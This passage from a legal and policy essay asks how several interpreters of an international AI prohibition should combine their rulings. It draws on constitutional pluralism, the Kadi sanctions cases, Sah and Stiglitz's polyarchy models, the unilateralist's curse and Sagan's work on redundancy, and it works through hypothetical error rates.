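That reply works only if there is time for a long dispute. On this argument, an unjust rule that nobody can overturn is much worse than a dispute that stays unsettled for a long time. Anyone who dislikes a rule can also contest it. For an AI prohibition, that includes the company that wants to release the model and the government that taxes the company.

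### Checks without vetoes

The most common pluralist argument borrows from the checks and balances in national constitutions. Krisch argues that no level of government has a good enough claim to rule the others. National governments neglect the foreigners their decisions affect, global bodies are too remote for most people to take part in, and regional bodies have some of both faults. Each level should therefore keep the right to challenge the others. A decision becomes settled, perhaps only provisionally, once the challenges die down.

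Krisch rejects an all-must-permit rule, although this sounds like one. He doesn't want any level to be able to dictate or veto a decision, and he fears that requiring the consent of so many players would end in deadlock. A could dispute B's permission and refuse to recognise it at home, but Krisch's scheme wouldn't make the developer wait for the outcome.

Krisch assumes that deadlock does more harm than a bad decision that stands until someone overturns it. That is plausible for most trade disputes. For a safety-critical prohibition, deadlock is usually the less harmful mistake, because the model stays unreleased. A pluralist who wanted checks to work against catastrophic risks would have to bring back the vetoes that Krisch wanted to avoid.

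### Public autonomy

Krisch thinks the benefits described so far are too conditional to justify pluralism by themselves. He also argues from public autonomy, the idea that people should make the rules they live under. He concludes that they should therefore have a say in which political community makes those rules, and that a theorist can't decide this for them by working out the ideal level of government.

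Krisch then turns to polls for what people seem to want. In a 2003 European survey, 54% of respondents saw themselves as Europeans as well as citizens of their own country, though most of these put their country first. In a 2007 poll in sixteen countries, between 26% and 78% of respondents, depending on the country, agreed that their country should be more willing to make decisions within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that wasn't its first choice. Krisch warns against reading too much into these polls. But he thinks they show divided loyalties, and that an order with no single ultimate authority reflects these better than national supremacy or a world constitution would.

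On this view, a body that claims authority deserves respect only if it has real social support and balances the claims of insiders against those of the outsiders it affects. Krisch criticizes the Basel Committee, which draws up financial regulation for countries that have no seat on it, and he thinks private regulation often fails the test too. A company ruling on its own AI model would therefore start with a weak claim to authority.

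The argument is about who may decide, and Krisch accepts Jeremy Waldron's point that the authoritative choice may be wrong. The argument therefore assumes that a community can survive its own wrong decisions. For an AI model that can spread across borders, it must also assume that everyone else can survive them.

### Cover's overlapping courts

Robert Cover's *The Uses of Jurisdictional Redundancy* (1981) is more directly about bad decisions. It defends the overlap between state and federal courts in the United States, where litigants can often bring the same dispute in either system. As Jay Tidmarsh summarised the argument in a review for Jotwell, competition between courts keeps the judicial process from becoming rigid when one system's judges protect their own interests, come under the influence of an ideology or resist new ideas. In the segregated South, for example, a black plaintiff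 could often hope for a fairer hearing from a federal judge than from a state judge whom white voters had elected. The main drawback is that courts need a complicated body of doctrine to manage the boundary between the two systems.

Lahav, in *Recovering the Social Value of Jurisdictional Redundancy*, also counts avoiding error among the benefits of redundancy. She argues that judges deciding how far to centralise litigation should consider, among other things, how deeply people disagree about the substance and how much harm inconsistent rulings would do. By that standard, prohibitions on catastrophic risks are poorly suited to redundancy wherever one permissive ruling is enough to let the act go ahead.

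The US Supreme Court is the final interpreter of federal law for Cover's courts, but who chooses which court hears a case matters more for his mechanism. Tidmarsh reviewed an article in which Helen Hershkoff and Luke Norris describe how corporations have exploited the overlap. Corporations keep some cases in federal court when that suits them and use arbitration clauses to keep consumers and employees out of it. Tidmarsh admits that he had accepted the value of redundancy on faith, and thinks the article calls for a reassessment if it is right.

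An AI developer deciding where to seek permission is in the same position as those corporations. Redundancy would protect the public only if people who feared the release could also go to a second forum, and if that forum could stop the release.

### Kadi and the UN sanctions list

Pluralists often cite the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, which obliged every UN member to freeze his assets. He had no hearing before any UN body. The EU implemented the listing through a regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU's courts.

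| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2001 | UN sanctions committee | Listed Kadi |
| 21 September 2005 | EU Court of First Instance | Upheld the freeze |
| 3 September 2008 | European Court of Justice | Annulled the EU measure against Kadi, but kept it in force for up to three months |
| 17 December 2009 | UN Security Council | Created an Ombudsperson to receive requests for removal from the list |
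| 5 October 2012 | UN sanctions committee | Removed Kadi from the list |
| 18 July 2013 | European Court of Justice | Held that the allegations did not justify the EU's freeze |

The lower court treated the UN Charter as the higher law and left little room for review, an approach that Krisch regards as constitutionalist. In 2008 the European Court of Justice refused to give effect to the listing without checking it against the fundamental rights in EU law, but it did not claim to annul the UN's decision. Kadi stayed on the UN list, and within three months the European Commission had sent him a summary of the reasons for his listing and frozen his assets again.

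Shaffer mentions judgments in Britain, Canada, Turkey and Pakistan that also put pressure on the UN by questioning its procedures. The Security Council removed a number of people from the list, revised its procedures several times and created the Ombudsperson, partly to prevent more lawsuits and keep governments carrying out its decisions. One explanation for the European court's firmness is that national constitutional courts might have stepped in to protect Kadi's rights if it had not.

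The checking worked because the Security Council relies on governments to freeze bank accounts. When courts made those governments' cooperation uncertain, the Council had a reason to change. A developer who releases a dangerous model from B's territory doesn't need A's cooperation, so A has much less leverage.

The correction was also slow. Nearly seven years passed between the listing and Kadi's first victory, and the UN took almost eleven to remove him. He was already off the list by the last judgment, in 2013. The judges found one of the reasons for listing him too vague and the others unsupported by evidence, but they didn't declare him innocent.

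If listing Kadi was a mistake, it was a restrictive error that officials could reverse even after a decade by lifting the freeze and returning his money. The AI equivalent would be a local court refusing to apply an international ban until someone produced evidence that the model was dangerous. *Kadi* is good evidence that rival interpreters can free someone from an unjustified restriction, but it is no evidence that they can stop a mistaken permission.

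*Kadi* was also mostly a conflict between different rules, the UN Charter and EU fundamental rights. *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011) came closer to a dispute over how to read one text. Britain had held a man in Iraq for more than three years without charge, relying on a Security Council resolution. The European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly, and the court found no such statement in the resolution. Shaffer uses the case to show that a court can formally respect an international body's authority while transforming its rules through interpretation. B could likewise change what "able" means through interpretation without denying that the prohibition binds it.

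### Three climate opinions

Pluralists also think that courts can come to agree without being forced to, and three recent advisory opinions on climate change provide a partial test. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea delivered its opinion in May 2024, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the ICJ published theirs in July 2025. None of these courts outranks the others, yet all three held that states must meet a demanding standard of care in limiting emissions.

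María Santillán concluded that the opinions marked a definitive shift from fragmentation towards a harmonised framework, because the courts had built on one another's findings. Akram AbdelMonem disputed this in Völkerrechtsblog's *Fragmentation Remains Out There* (2025), arguing that the rules in Santillán's examples had never conflicted. The law of the sea already recognises that marine pollution harms people, so the courts did not have to reconcile it with human rights law to read the two together.

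AbdelMonem finds that where conflicts were more likely, the courts avoided them or diverged. The ICJ set aside trade and investment law, then found no actual inconsistency between the climate treaties and other relevant rules. The Inter-American Court acknowledged that investment treaties often clash with environmental obligations and called for a balance, but didn't explain how to strike one.

The courts also disagreed about the principle that states have common but differentiated responsibilities for the climate, which in practice requires more of richer states. The Inter-American Court used the principle to guide its interpretation across human rights and environmental law. The ICJ held that it helps to interpret treaties but creates no new obligations. The law of the sea tribunal found only some elements of the principle in the treaty it was applying.

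Santillán can fairly say that the courts agreed without a superior court ordering them to. But this was a mild test, because the opinions were only advisory, so no government had to choose between contradictory orders, and the courts were answering different questions under different treaties. The three courts also relied on the same scientific reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so they did not confirm the facts independently. The dispute between A and B is more like the clash between investment treaties and climate obligations, because one side forbids what the other allows. The opinions offer little evidence that courts align on their own on that kind of question.

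### De Boer and Halberstam on shared rules

Tom de Boer reviewed *Beyond Constitutionalism*, the book in which Krisch developed his case, and objected that its examples were too benign. National courts might reject international law for parochial reasons, and a pluralist order would have no rule to stop them. Krisch conceded in *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2* that this was "not implausible" and that no outside legal constraint would keep a legal order from making such mistakes.

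Krisch replied that a global constitution would contain serious mistakes too, since powerful states would write it. De Boer had called the Security Council veto a mistake and suggested that national courts might counteract it by resisting some of the Council's decisions. Krisch pointed out that this suggestion already gives up on strict hierarchy.

That argument works well against a constitution for the whole world, but less well against a final interpreter for one narrow prohibition. States could let a single body decide what "able to copy itself" means without settling who should govern everything else.

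Halberstam, in *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2*, complains that Krisch makes his case look strong by comparing pluralism with a rigid constitutionalism. Halberstam distinguishes between legal systems that merely coexist and systems with constitutional ties. If the United States and Egypt both claim the right to apply their competition law to the same conduct, they may have little in common beyond that conflict. The EU and the UN, which can disagree about sanctions, have closer ties. Where such ties exist, each system's constitution commits it to recognise the other, and officials on both sides argue about legitimacy in terms the other side understands.

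Krisch discusses "interface norms", the rules by which each legal order decides how to treat the others' decisions, but he considers them only moral demands. Halberstam replies that they come from constitutional law and practice, and that Krisch therefore hasn't abandoned constitutionalism. Krisch generally answers proposals for a shared framework by arguing that such a framework requires some common values and a willingness to engage, and that where these are missing, people will fight over the framework instead.

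If Krisch is right about that, pluralism has the same weakness, because it also relies on interpreters taking one another seriously. European courts have had decades to form this habit, but regulators in rival AI powers mostly have not. A treaty would therefore have to create ties between them explicitly, for instance by requiring B to answer A's reasons in writing before B permits a release.

### Shaffer on choosing the amount of hierarchy

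Shaffer agrees with much of Krisch's argument but thinks Krisch applies it too widely. Krisch's three case studies, on human rights, UN sanctions and genetically modified food, all centre on Europe. Shaffer doubts that most people in the United States, Brazil, China or India would say they live in a postnational world. He would choose the amount of hierarchy according to the problem. He thinks international institutions and common norms should play a larger role in dealing with genocide, nuclear weapons trafficking and the climate.

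Shaffer's main reason is that some goods, such as a stable climate, depend on the combined efforts of many states. Each state would prefer to leave the work to the others, and will hold back unless it trusts them to do their share. Pluralism makes that trust harder to establish, and he thinks the problem is worse when a response is urgent.

How well several interpreters work depends on the subject, as the dispute over genetically modified food shows. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the EU in a case about its approvals, but in open-ended terms that left room for negotiation. Krisch counts this as a success because communities with different values could go on disagreeing. The EU's stricter approach even gained some influence abroad, as Argentina barred farmers from planting modified seeds that the EU had not yet approved, so that stray grains wouldn't shut its exports out of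 Europe. But the EU had this influence because it could inspect shipments and turn them away at the border, which it can't do with an AI model that copies itself over the internet.

Krisch allows for some hierarchy under pluralism. He told de Boer that strong institutions remain possible as long as no common framework imposes them on the legal orders involved. States could therefore agree to obey one interpreter of an AI prohibition and still count as pluralists. They would also keep the power to reconsider that agreement, and a state is most likely to do so when a ruling blocks something it badly wants.

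### Governments that want to escape

Kelemen and Pech, in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019), object to constitutional pluralism because of the governments that have used it. They describe the theory as a way to avoid open conflict between the EU's top court and national constitutional courts over who decides where EU powers end. Scholars proposed leaving that question unanswered and relying on dialogue and restraint. This was workable while the courts acted in good faith. But Hungary's government then defied EU asylum rules, arguing that control over migration was part of the country's constitutional identity, and Poland's government cited constitutional pluralists to defend its attack on judicial independence.

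Kelemen and Pech compare these claims to nullification, the doctrine that American states may disregard federal laws they consider unconstitutional. Segregationists revived it after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. They think the idea itself is unsound, not just Hungary and Poland's use of it. If Germany's respected constitutional court may defy EU law in the name of constitutional identity, a court under a government's control can claim the same right.

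Two later rulings partly support them. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the EU's top court had exceeded its powers when it upheld a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. The German court gave the bank three months to show that the programme was proportionate. Poland's prime minister praised the decision. At his request, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held on 7 October 2021 that parts of the EU treaties, as EU institutions interpreted them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. The ruling party's majority in parliament had elected most of the tribunal's judges.

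The German conflict faded. The central bank supplied more documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them the same year, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law. Pluralists can reasonably claim this as the mutual accommodation they predicted. The Polish ruling led to no such accommodation under the government of the time, which was using the ruling to shield its changes to the judiciary from EU review. The Commission took Poland to court.

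Defenders of constitutional pluralism reply that one can recognise abuse from what a claim protects, how the court came to make it, and whether the court engages with the other side. Krisch's test of public autonomy would also deny respect to a captured court. But without a final interpreter, every court applies such tests to itself. Without defying the prohibition, a government that wanted to protect its AI industry could appoint a panel that agreed with B about the word "able", cite B's reasoning, and let the developer proceed.

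## When does adding an interpreter make a dangerous error less likely?

A government that adds a compliant panel as an interpreter gives the developer another way to get permission if one interpreter's approval is enough, but changes nothing if every interpreter must approve.

The rule for combining readings matters just as much when no interpreter is compliant and all are honestly trying to apply the prohibition. Depending on the rule, adding two interpreters can make a dangerous release almost three times as likely or a hundredth as likely.

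### Three honest interpreters

Suppose $n$ interpreters each rule on the same system. Each permits a dangerous system by mistake with probability $p$ and forbids a safe one by mistake with probability $q$. Assume for now that the mistakes are independent, so an error by one interpreter doesn't make an error by another any more likely. The chance that a dangerous system passes is

$$\text{any-permits: } 1-(1-p)^n$$

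$$\text{all-must-permit: } p^n$$

$$\text{majority: } \sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Under an any-permits rule, a dangerous system stays out only if all $n$ interpreters refuse it, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Under an all-must-permit rule, it gets in only if all $n$ are wrong. The majority formula sums the probabilities of each way more than half can be wrong, which for three interpreters is $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$.

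The pattern reverses for safe systems. An any-permits rule blocks a safe system with probability $q^n$, because every interpreter has to refuse it by mistake. An all-must-permit rule blocks it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, because one mistaken refusal is enough.

Take three interpreters who each permit 10% of dangerous systems and forbid 20% of safe ones (the rates are hypothetical).

| Arrangement | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
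|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 10% | 20% |
| Three, any-permits | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Three, majority | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Three, all-must-permit | 0.1% | 48.8% |

The interpreters are equally good in every row. Majority rule makes both kinds of error less often than the single interpreter does, because each interpreter is right more often than not and their mistakes tend to cancel out. The all-must-permit rule stops nearly every dangerous system but blocks almost half of the safe ones.

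Economists have studied this trade-off since *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986). They compared two ways of choosing investment projects when everyone who judges a project makes mistakes. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. They showed that a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy but also more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

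Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, brought both kinds of error into the study of public agencies. Martin Landau had defended duplication in government as insurance against the failure of any one agency. Heimann expanded Landau's theory and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A space agency can fail by launching a faulty shuttle or by grounding a sound one, so a spare office could help or hurt. It prevents needless delays if it can approve a launch that the first office refused, but it makes the crew safer only if it can stop a launch that the first office approved.

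### Who may appeal to the final interpreter

The "hierarchy" in Sah and Stiglitz is an all-must-permit rule. The higher bureau never sees the projects that the lower one rejected, so it can't overturn a refusal. The constitutionalists' hierarchy is different because a supreme court can overturn both refusals and permissions.

A final interpreter that rules alone has the same error rates as the single interpreter in the table. But if it hears appeals, its effect depends on who can appeal. Suppose a national regulator rules first, and an international body with the same error rates reviews each appealed case afresh and independently.

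- If only developers appeal, a dangerous system gets two chances. It passes 19% of the time, and 4% of safe systems fail.
- If only opponents of a release appeal, and always do, a dangerous system has to get past both bodies. It passes 1% of the time, and 36% of safe systems fail.
- If the losing side always appeals, the national ruling makes no difference, and the rates are the final body's own 10% and 20%.

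Constitutionalists who want a world court for AI prohibitions could end up with something close to an any-permits rule, under which a release goes ahead if either the regulator or the court allows it. A developer whose product a regulator has banned has an obvious reason to appeal, but a member of the public who fears a release may not hear about it in time and may have no right to bring a case.

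Sah and Stiglitz also note that a rule can use vetoes instead of approvals. Letting a project go ahead unless both reviewers veto it has the same result as letting it go ahead when either approves. Likewise, a treaty that allowed any release no interpreter objected to would in principle be as strict as one that required every interpreter's permission. But it would need more coordination, because every interpreter would have to learn of the release and get its objection to the others in time.

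### How much worse a disaster has to be

The all-must-permit rule prevents disasters by giving up benefits, so whether it is worth having depends on how the two compare. Let $d$ be the share of systems that are dangerous, $H$ the harm from releasing one of them, and $B$ the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. With one interpreter, the expected loss per system is

$$d\,p\,H + (1-d)\,q\,B,$$

and with $n$ interpreters under the all-must-permit rule it is

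$$d\,p^n H + (1-d)\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]B.$$

Setting the second expression below the first and rearranging gives the condition for the all-must-permit rule to be better:

$$\frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{1-(1-q)^n-q}{p-p^n}.$$

If 1% of systems are dangerous, the right-hand side is $99 \times 0.288/0.099 = 288$, so the harm from a dangerous release has to be more than 288 times the benefit lost by blocking a safe system.

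If 1,000 of 100,000 systems are dangerous, one interpreter lets through 100 of the dangerous systems and blocks 19,800 safe ones. Three interpreters, each with a veto, together let through one dangerous system and block 48,312 safe ones. The two extra interpreters stop 99 more dangerous systems but block 28,512 more safe ones, or 288 for each additional dangerous system stopped.

The required ratio of harm to benefit depends heavily on how common dangerous systems are. It is about 26 to 1 if one system in ten is dangerous, and about 2,900 to 1 if one in a thousand is.

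A prohibition that guards against catastrophe easily reaches a harm-to-benefit ratio of 288, because delaying a slightly better coding assistant does very little harm compared with a disaster that kills thousands of people. But majority rule is a better comparison than a single interpreter, since it already stops more dangerous systems and blocks fewer safe ones. Compared with majority rule, the all-must-permit rule stops 27 more dangerous systems and blocks 38,016 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous system is at least 1,408 times the benefit of a safe one.

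Sah and Stiglitz explain this in terms of "mixed reviews", where some reviewers accept a system and others reject it. Every rule gives the same result when all the reviewers agree, so the rules differ only in how they treat mixed reviews. With the error rates used here, only about one in 1,400 of the systems that receive two permissions and one refusal is dangerous. Obeying a lone refusal therefore makes sense only if one disaster outweighs the lost benefits of about 1,400 safe systems.

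Comparing all the rules in this way, along with a complete ban, shows which has the lowest expected loss at each level of harm.

| Harm of a dangerous release, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe one | Best rule for three interpreters |
|---|---|
| Below 39 | Any-permits |
| 39 to 1,408 | Majority |
| 1,408 to about 50,700 | All-must-permit |
| Above about 50,700 | Forbid everything |

In the low range, pluralists are right to favor second chances. Sah and Stiglitz found the same for ordinary business. When good and bad projects are equally common and equally large, a polyarchy earns more than a hierarchy if each reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

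In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees, which fall between hierarchies and polyarchies, and worked out how large they should be and how much consensus they should require. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient.

The last row of the table supports having several interpreters. With only one, it would be better to forbid every system once a disaster was about 800 times as bad as a lost benefit, because a 10% error rate would be too dangerous. With three independent interpreters who each have a veto, forbidding every system would be better only once a disaster was about 50,700 times as bad. So a developer of a safe but worrying system may want more interpreters, since with only one the sensible policy might be a ban.

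Each extra veto is harder to justify than the one before. Adding a second interpreter is worthwhile at a ratio of at least 176, a third at 1,408, and a fourth at about 11,300. The required ratio grows eightfold each time because a safe system is eight times as likely as a dangerous one to get past any one interpreter (80% versus 10%).

### The unilateralist's curse

Under an any-permits rule, things can go wrong even if nobody is greedy or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take an action that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they estimate that the action's value is positive. Whether the action is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be higher when there are more people.

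In the model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, one person alone would take the action about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about half.

Their clearest historical case is the European rabbit in Australia. Few wild rabbits lived there in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen, reportedly because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and everyone else's restraint did not prevent it.

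An interpreter who knows about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a rational agent would ask how good the action would look if everyone else had decided against it, since the agent's decision matters only in that case. In one version of their model, an agent acting alone should proceed whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four agents, at least 1 standard deviation. They doubt that people can do this sort of calculation well in practice. An AI regulator could do something roughly equivalent by treating a permission as suspect if every other regulator has refused it, and finding out why before issuing it.

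They also consider rules for deciding together. One is to let the tallest person decide, which removes the curse by leaving a single decision-maker. This is the constitutionalist solution, with height standing in for legal authority, and its weakness is that nothing protects the group from the tallest person's mistakes. A majority vote does better in their simulations, as it does in the table. They also suggest deferring to existing laws, but warn that where the law is only national, the same problem arises between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

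The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. The all-must-permit rule has the same fault, which is why 48.8% of safe systems fail under it.

Critics can point to many admirable people in history who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access presumably opposed it. They admit it isn't clear that the world would have gone better if everyone had followed their advice, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also think that people in the past may have been too deferential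 for other reasons, so the curse would have pushed them towards the right amount of boldness.

This history is weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because if a past dissenter had caused a global catastrophe, there might be nobody left to weigh it against the successes. Ellsberg's case also supports the right to publish evidence more than the right to release a product. An AI regulator could protect whistleblowers and still require more than one interpreter's permission for a release.

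### When the mistakes are shared

The 0.1% in the table depends on multiplying three independent probabilities. Regulators who read the same test report don't make independent mistakes.

Suppose that on half of all occasions the three interpreters rely on the same evidence and so reach the same verdict, right or wrong. On the other half they judge independently. If $c$ is the share of occasions on which they judge as one, a dangerous system passes an all-must-permit rule with probability

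$$c\,p + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

With $c = 0.5$ this is $0.05 + 0.0005$, or about 5%. The vetoes halve the risk compared with one interpreter, whereas independent vetoes would divide it by a hundred. Even a hundred regulators would let through 5% of dangerous systems, because the first term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. If the three judge as one on only 1% of occasions, the risk still doubles from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

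Sharing evidence brings the risk under every rule closer to that of a single interpreter. Under an any-permits rule, it lowers the risk from 27.1% to about 18.6%, because the developer has fewer separate chances of finding an optimistic interpreter. Where every interpreter has a veto, sharing evidence removes some of the protection the vetoes were meant to provide, though it may still be worthwhile if the common tests are much better than those the interpreters would run separately. Advocates of pooled testing should therefore check which rule applies.

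When half the verdicts are shared, majority rule has the lowest expected loss until a disaster is about 1,300 times as bad as a lost benefit. Beyond that, it is better to forbid everything. The all-must-permit rule is no longer the best choice at any level of harm. The exact figures depend on the hypothetical error rates, but the reason applies more generally. Agreement among interpreters who copied one another is weak evidence of safety, so if the stakes are high enough, even unanimous permission doesn't justify allowing the action.

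Interpreters who read a prohibition differently can make a dangerous error less likely, although constitutionalists regard such differences as a defect. For example, A's tests catch models that are dangerous only without their safeguards, and B's tests miss them. If A and B never missed the same dangerous system, none would get past both, whereas independent mistakes would sometimes coincide. But this works only if each interpreter can veto a release. If either can permit a release alone, a dangerous system can get out when only one of them misses it.

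### How extra checks can backfire

Interpreters and developers may also behave differently once they know there are other checks. Sagan (2004) raised this concern about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, as American officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identified three ways extra guards could make a site less secure.

The first is an error that disables the whole system at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), which simulates Sagan's ideas, illustrates this error with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the other stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, each added guard might be an insider who helps the attackers.

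For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably theft. An interpreter that wants to test a model without its safeguards may need a copy of the model's files, which could be stolen. Suppose each interpreter holding a dangerous model has a 1% chance of having it stolen. With two interpreters under an all-must-permit rule, the model gets out through a mistaken permission or a theft about 2.97% of the time. A third interpreter raises this to 3.07%, because the extra copy adds more risk of theft than the extra veto removes risk of mistaken permission. Letting interpreters test the model on the developer's own computers would avoid much of this problem, but then they would all depend on the developer's security and equipment.

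Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they believe someone else will catch the mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking explains the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches had apparently been installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed the craft.

How much shirking matters depends on how quickly it grows with each added interpreter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes a version of Sagan's model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that six guards do nothing. If interpreters lost effectiveness at the same rate, starting from a 10% error rate for one, the risk would fall to about 6% with two or three interpreters who each had a veto,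 return to 9% with four, and reach 17% with five, which is worse than with one.

Bunn thinks this version is too pessimistic. If each new guard instead reduces the others' current effectiveness by 15%, their effectiveness never reaches zero. Under the same assumption for interpreters, the risk is about 4% with three, four or five vetoes. Bunn adds that extra people can sometimes make each person more effective. For example, guards are more likely to fight rather than run away if they expect to win. A small regulator might likewise find it easier to refuse a powerful company if two other regulators were examining the same model.

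The third mechanism is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman gives the example of drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts. Similarly, a developer might submit more dangerous systems if it trusted three regulators to catch them. With independent vetoes, overcompensation could hardly cancel the benefit of the extra interpreters, because dangerous systems would have to rise from 1% to 100% of submissions before as many got through as with one interpreter. But if the interpreters share half their verdicts, a rise to 2% would be enough.

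Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Infiltration by insiders could make security decline as the guard force grew. Shirking was inefficient and made the damage from infiltration worse. Overcompensation didn't backfire by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. Ghaffarzadegan notes that one of Sagan's critics thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Sagan's argument doesn't show that extra guards usually do harm, and according to Bunn, Sagan never recommended against adding them.

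### Interpreters with their own interests

Reviewers sometimes have good reason to loosen their standards. Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be and found that those in a hierarchy are less strict, since someone else will check each project they accept. Reviewers in a polyarchy are stricter, because nobody will check their acceptances and many of the projects they see have already been turned down by another firm. This narrows the gap between the rules. A regulator with two others behind it might sensibly accept a few more dangerous systems in order to block fewer safe ones, whereas one that shirks accepts more dangerous systems to save itself time, without blocking fewer safe ones.

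Giving each interpreter a veto can make a dangerous error less likely even if each one errs much more often than a single interpreter would. If three independent interpreters must all permit a system, each would have to wrongly permit about 46% of dangerous systems before the three together did as badly as a single interpreter who wrongly permits 10%. Under majority rule, the figure is about 20%.

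An interpreter might also work hard on the wrong things. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an agency whose overseer can veto its rules but can see only part of its effort. Oversight can improve the rules, but the agency does too much of the work the overseer can see and too little of the rest. An AI regulator that had to persuade two others might run hundreds of routine tests because they look thorough in a report, and spend less time thinking about what the tests could have missed.

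Where several bodies hold vetoes, each may also leave the close reading to the others. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a game-theoretic model of the separation of powers in which the players pay attention only some of the time. Occasionally a bill passes that none of them has examined closely, and the outcome can be worse than with a single decision-maker. The model doesn't imply that this happens most of the time, but with a safety-critical prohibition, one such lapse might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

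Some interpreters may not want to enforce the prohibition. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier theories of redundancy took the behaviour of agencies as given. Ting's model allows agencies to have goals opposed to those of the politicians who employ them. Giving every interpreter a veto is a good defence against industry capture but a bad one against obstruction. In the three-interpreter example, if one interpreter permits everything, every dangerous system passes an any-permits rule and 19% pass a majority vote, but only 1% pass an all-must-permit rule. If one refuses everything, perhaps to protect its own country's companies, no safe system passes an all-must-permit rule.

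### Unknown error rates and the cost of refusing

The formulas show that the right arrangement for a particular prohibition depends on how often an AI interpreter permits a dangerous system, how often it blocks a safe one, how strongly different interpreters' mistakes are correlated, and what share of systems are dangerous. Nobody knows these quantities, so the formulas can't determine which arrangement is right. They do show that a claim such as "more oversight is safer" is incomplete until someone specifies the rule for combining the interpreters' results.

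Some of these facts can be measured. Bunn says there was no public data on how guards' effectiveness changes with their numbers, but he suggests collecting it from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. For AI prohibitions, an independent team could similarly build test systems, some with a hidden dangerous ability, and send the same ones to every interpreter. The team could then measure how often each interpreter was wrong and how often they were wrong about the same systems. Bunn warns that guards know when an exercise is happening. Interpreters might also be more careful if they suspected a test, so the results would probably understate shirking. The team would also have to choose between A's reading of "able" and B's before it could count either one's ruling as a mistake.

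In the model, a refusal is also final, but developers can usually change a system and apply again, which makes restrictive errors less harmful. However, if a developer can resubmit the same dangerous system and each ruling is independent, repeated attempts make a single interpreter work like an any-permits rule. A system with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If three interpreters must all permit it, that chance is 0.5%.

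Finally, blocking a safe system may also lead to deaths. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* extends the study of NASA to the US Food and Drug Administration's handling of new AIDS drugs. Patients can die from a harmful drug that the agency approves or while waiting for a good one. Patients could likewise die without an AI system that would find treatments faster or spot cancers that doctors miss. If blocking a typical safe system led to ten deaths, a dangerous release would have to kill about 2,900 people before three vetoes were better than one interpreter, and about 14,000 before they were better than a majority vote.

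## Can interpreters experiment when a mistake cannot be undone?

The model kept each interpreter's error rate fixed, but real interpreters can learn from what happens after a ruling. If B permits something that A forbids, A can watch the results in B's territory and then keep or change its own reading. Krisch's argument from adaptation depends on this kind of learning, and American lawyers have a much older version of the argument.

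### Brandeis's laboratories

The older version comes from a 1932 US Supreme Court case about an ice plant. A 1925 law let Oklahoma refuse to license a new ice plant in a town whose existing plants met the public's needs. A man named Liebmann began building one in Oklahoma City without a licence, and the New State Ice Company, a licensed rival, sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Liebmann, holding that the law violated his right to enter an ordinary business.

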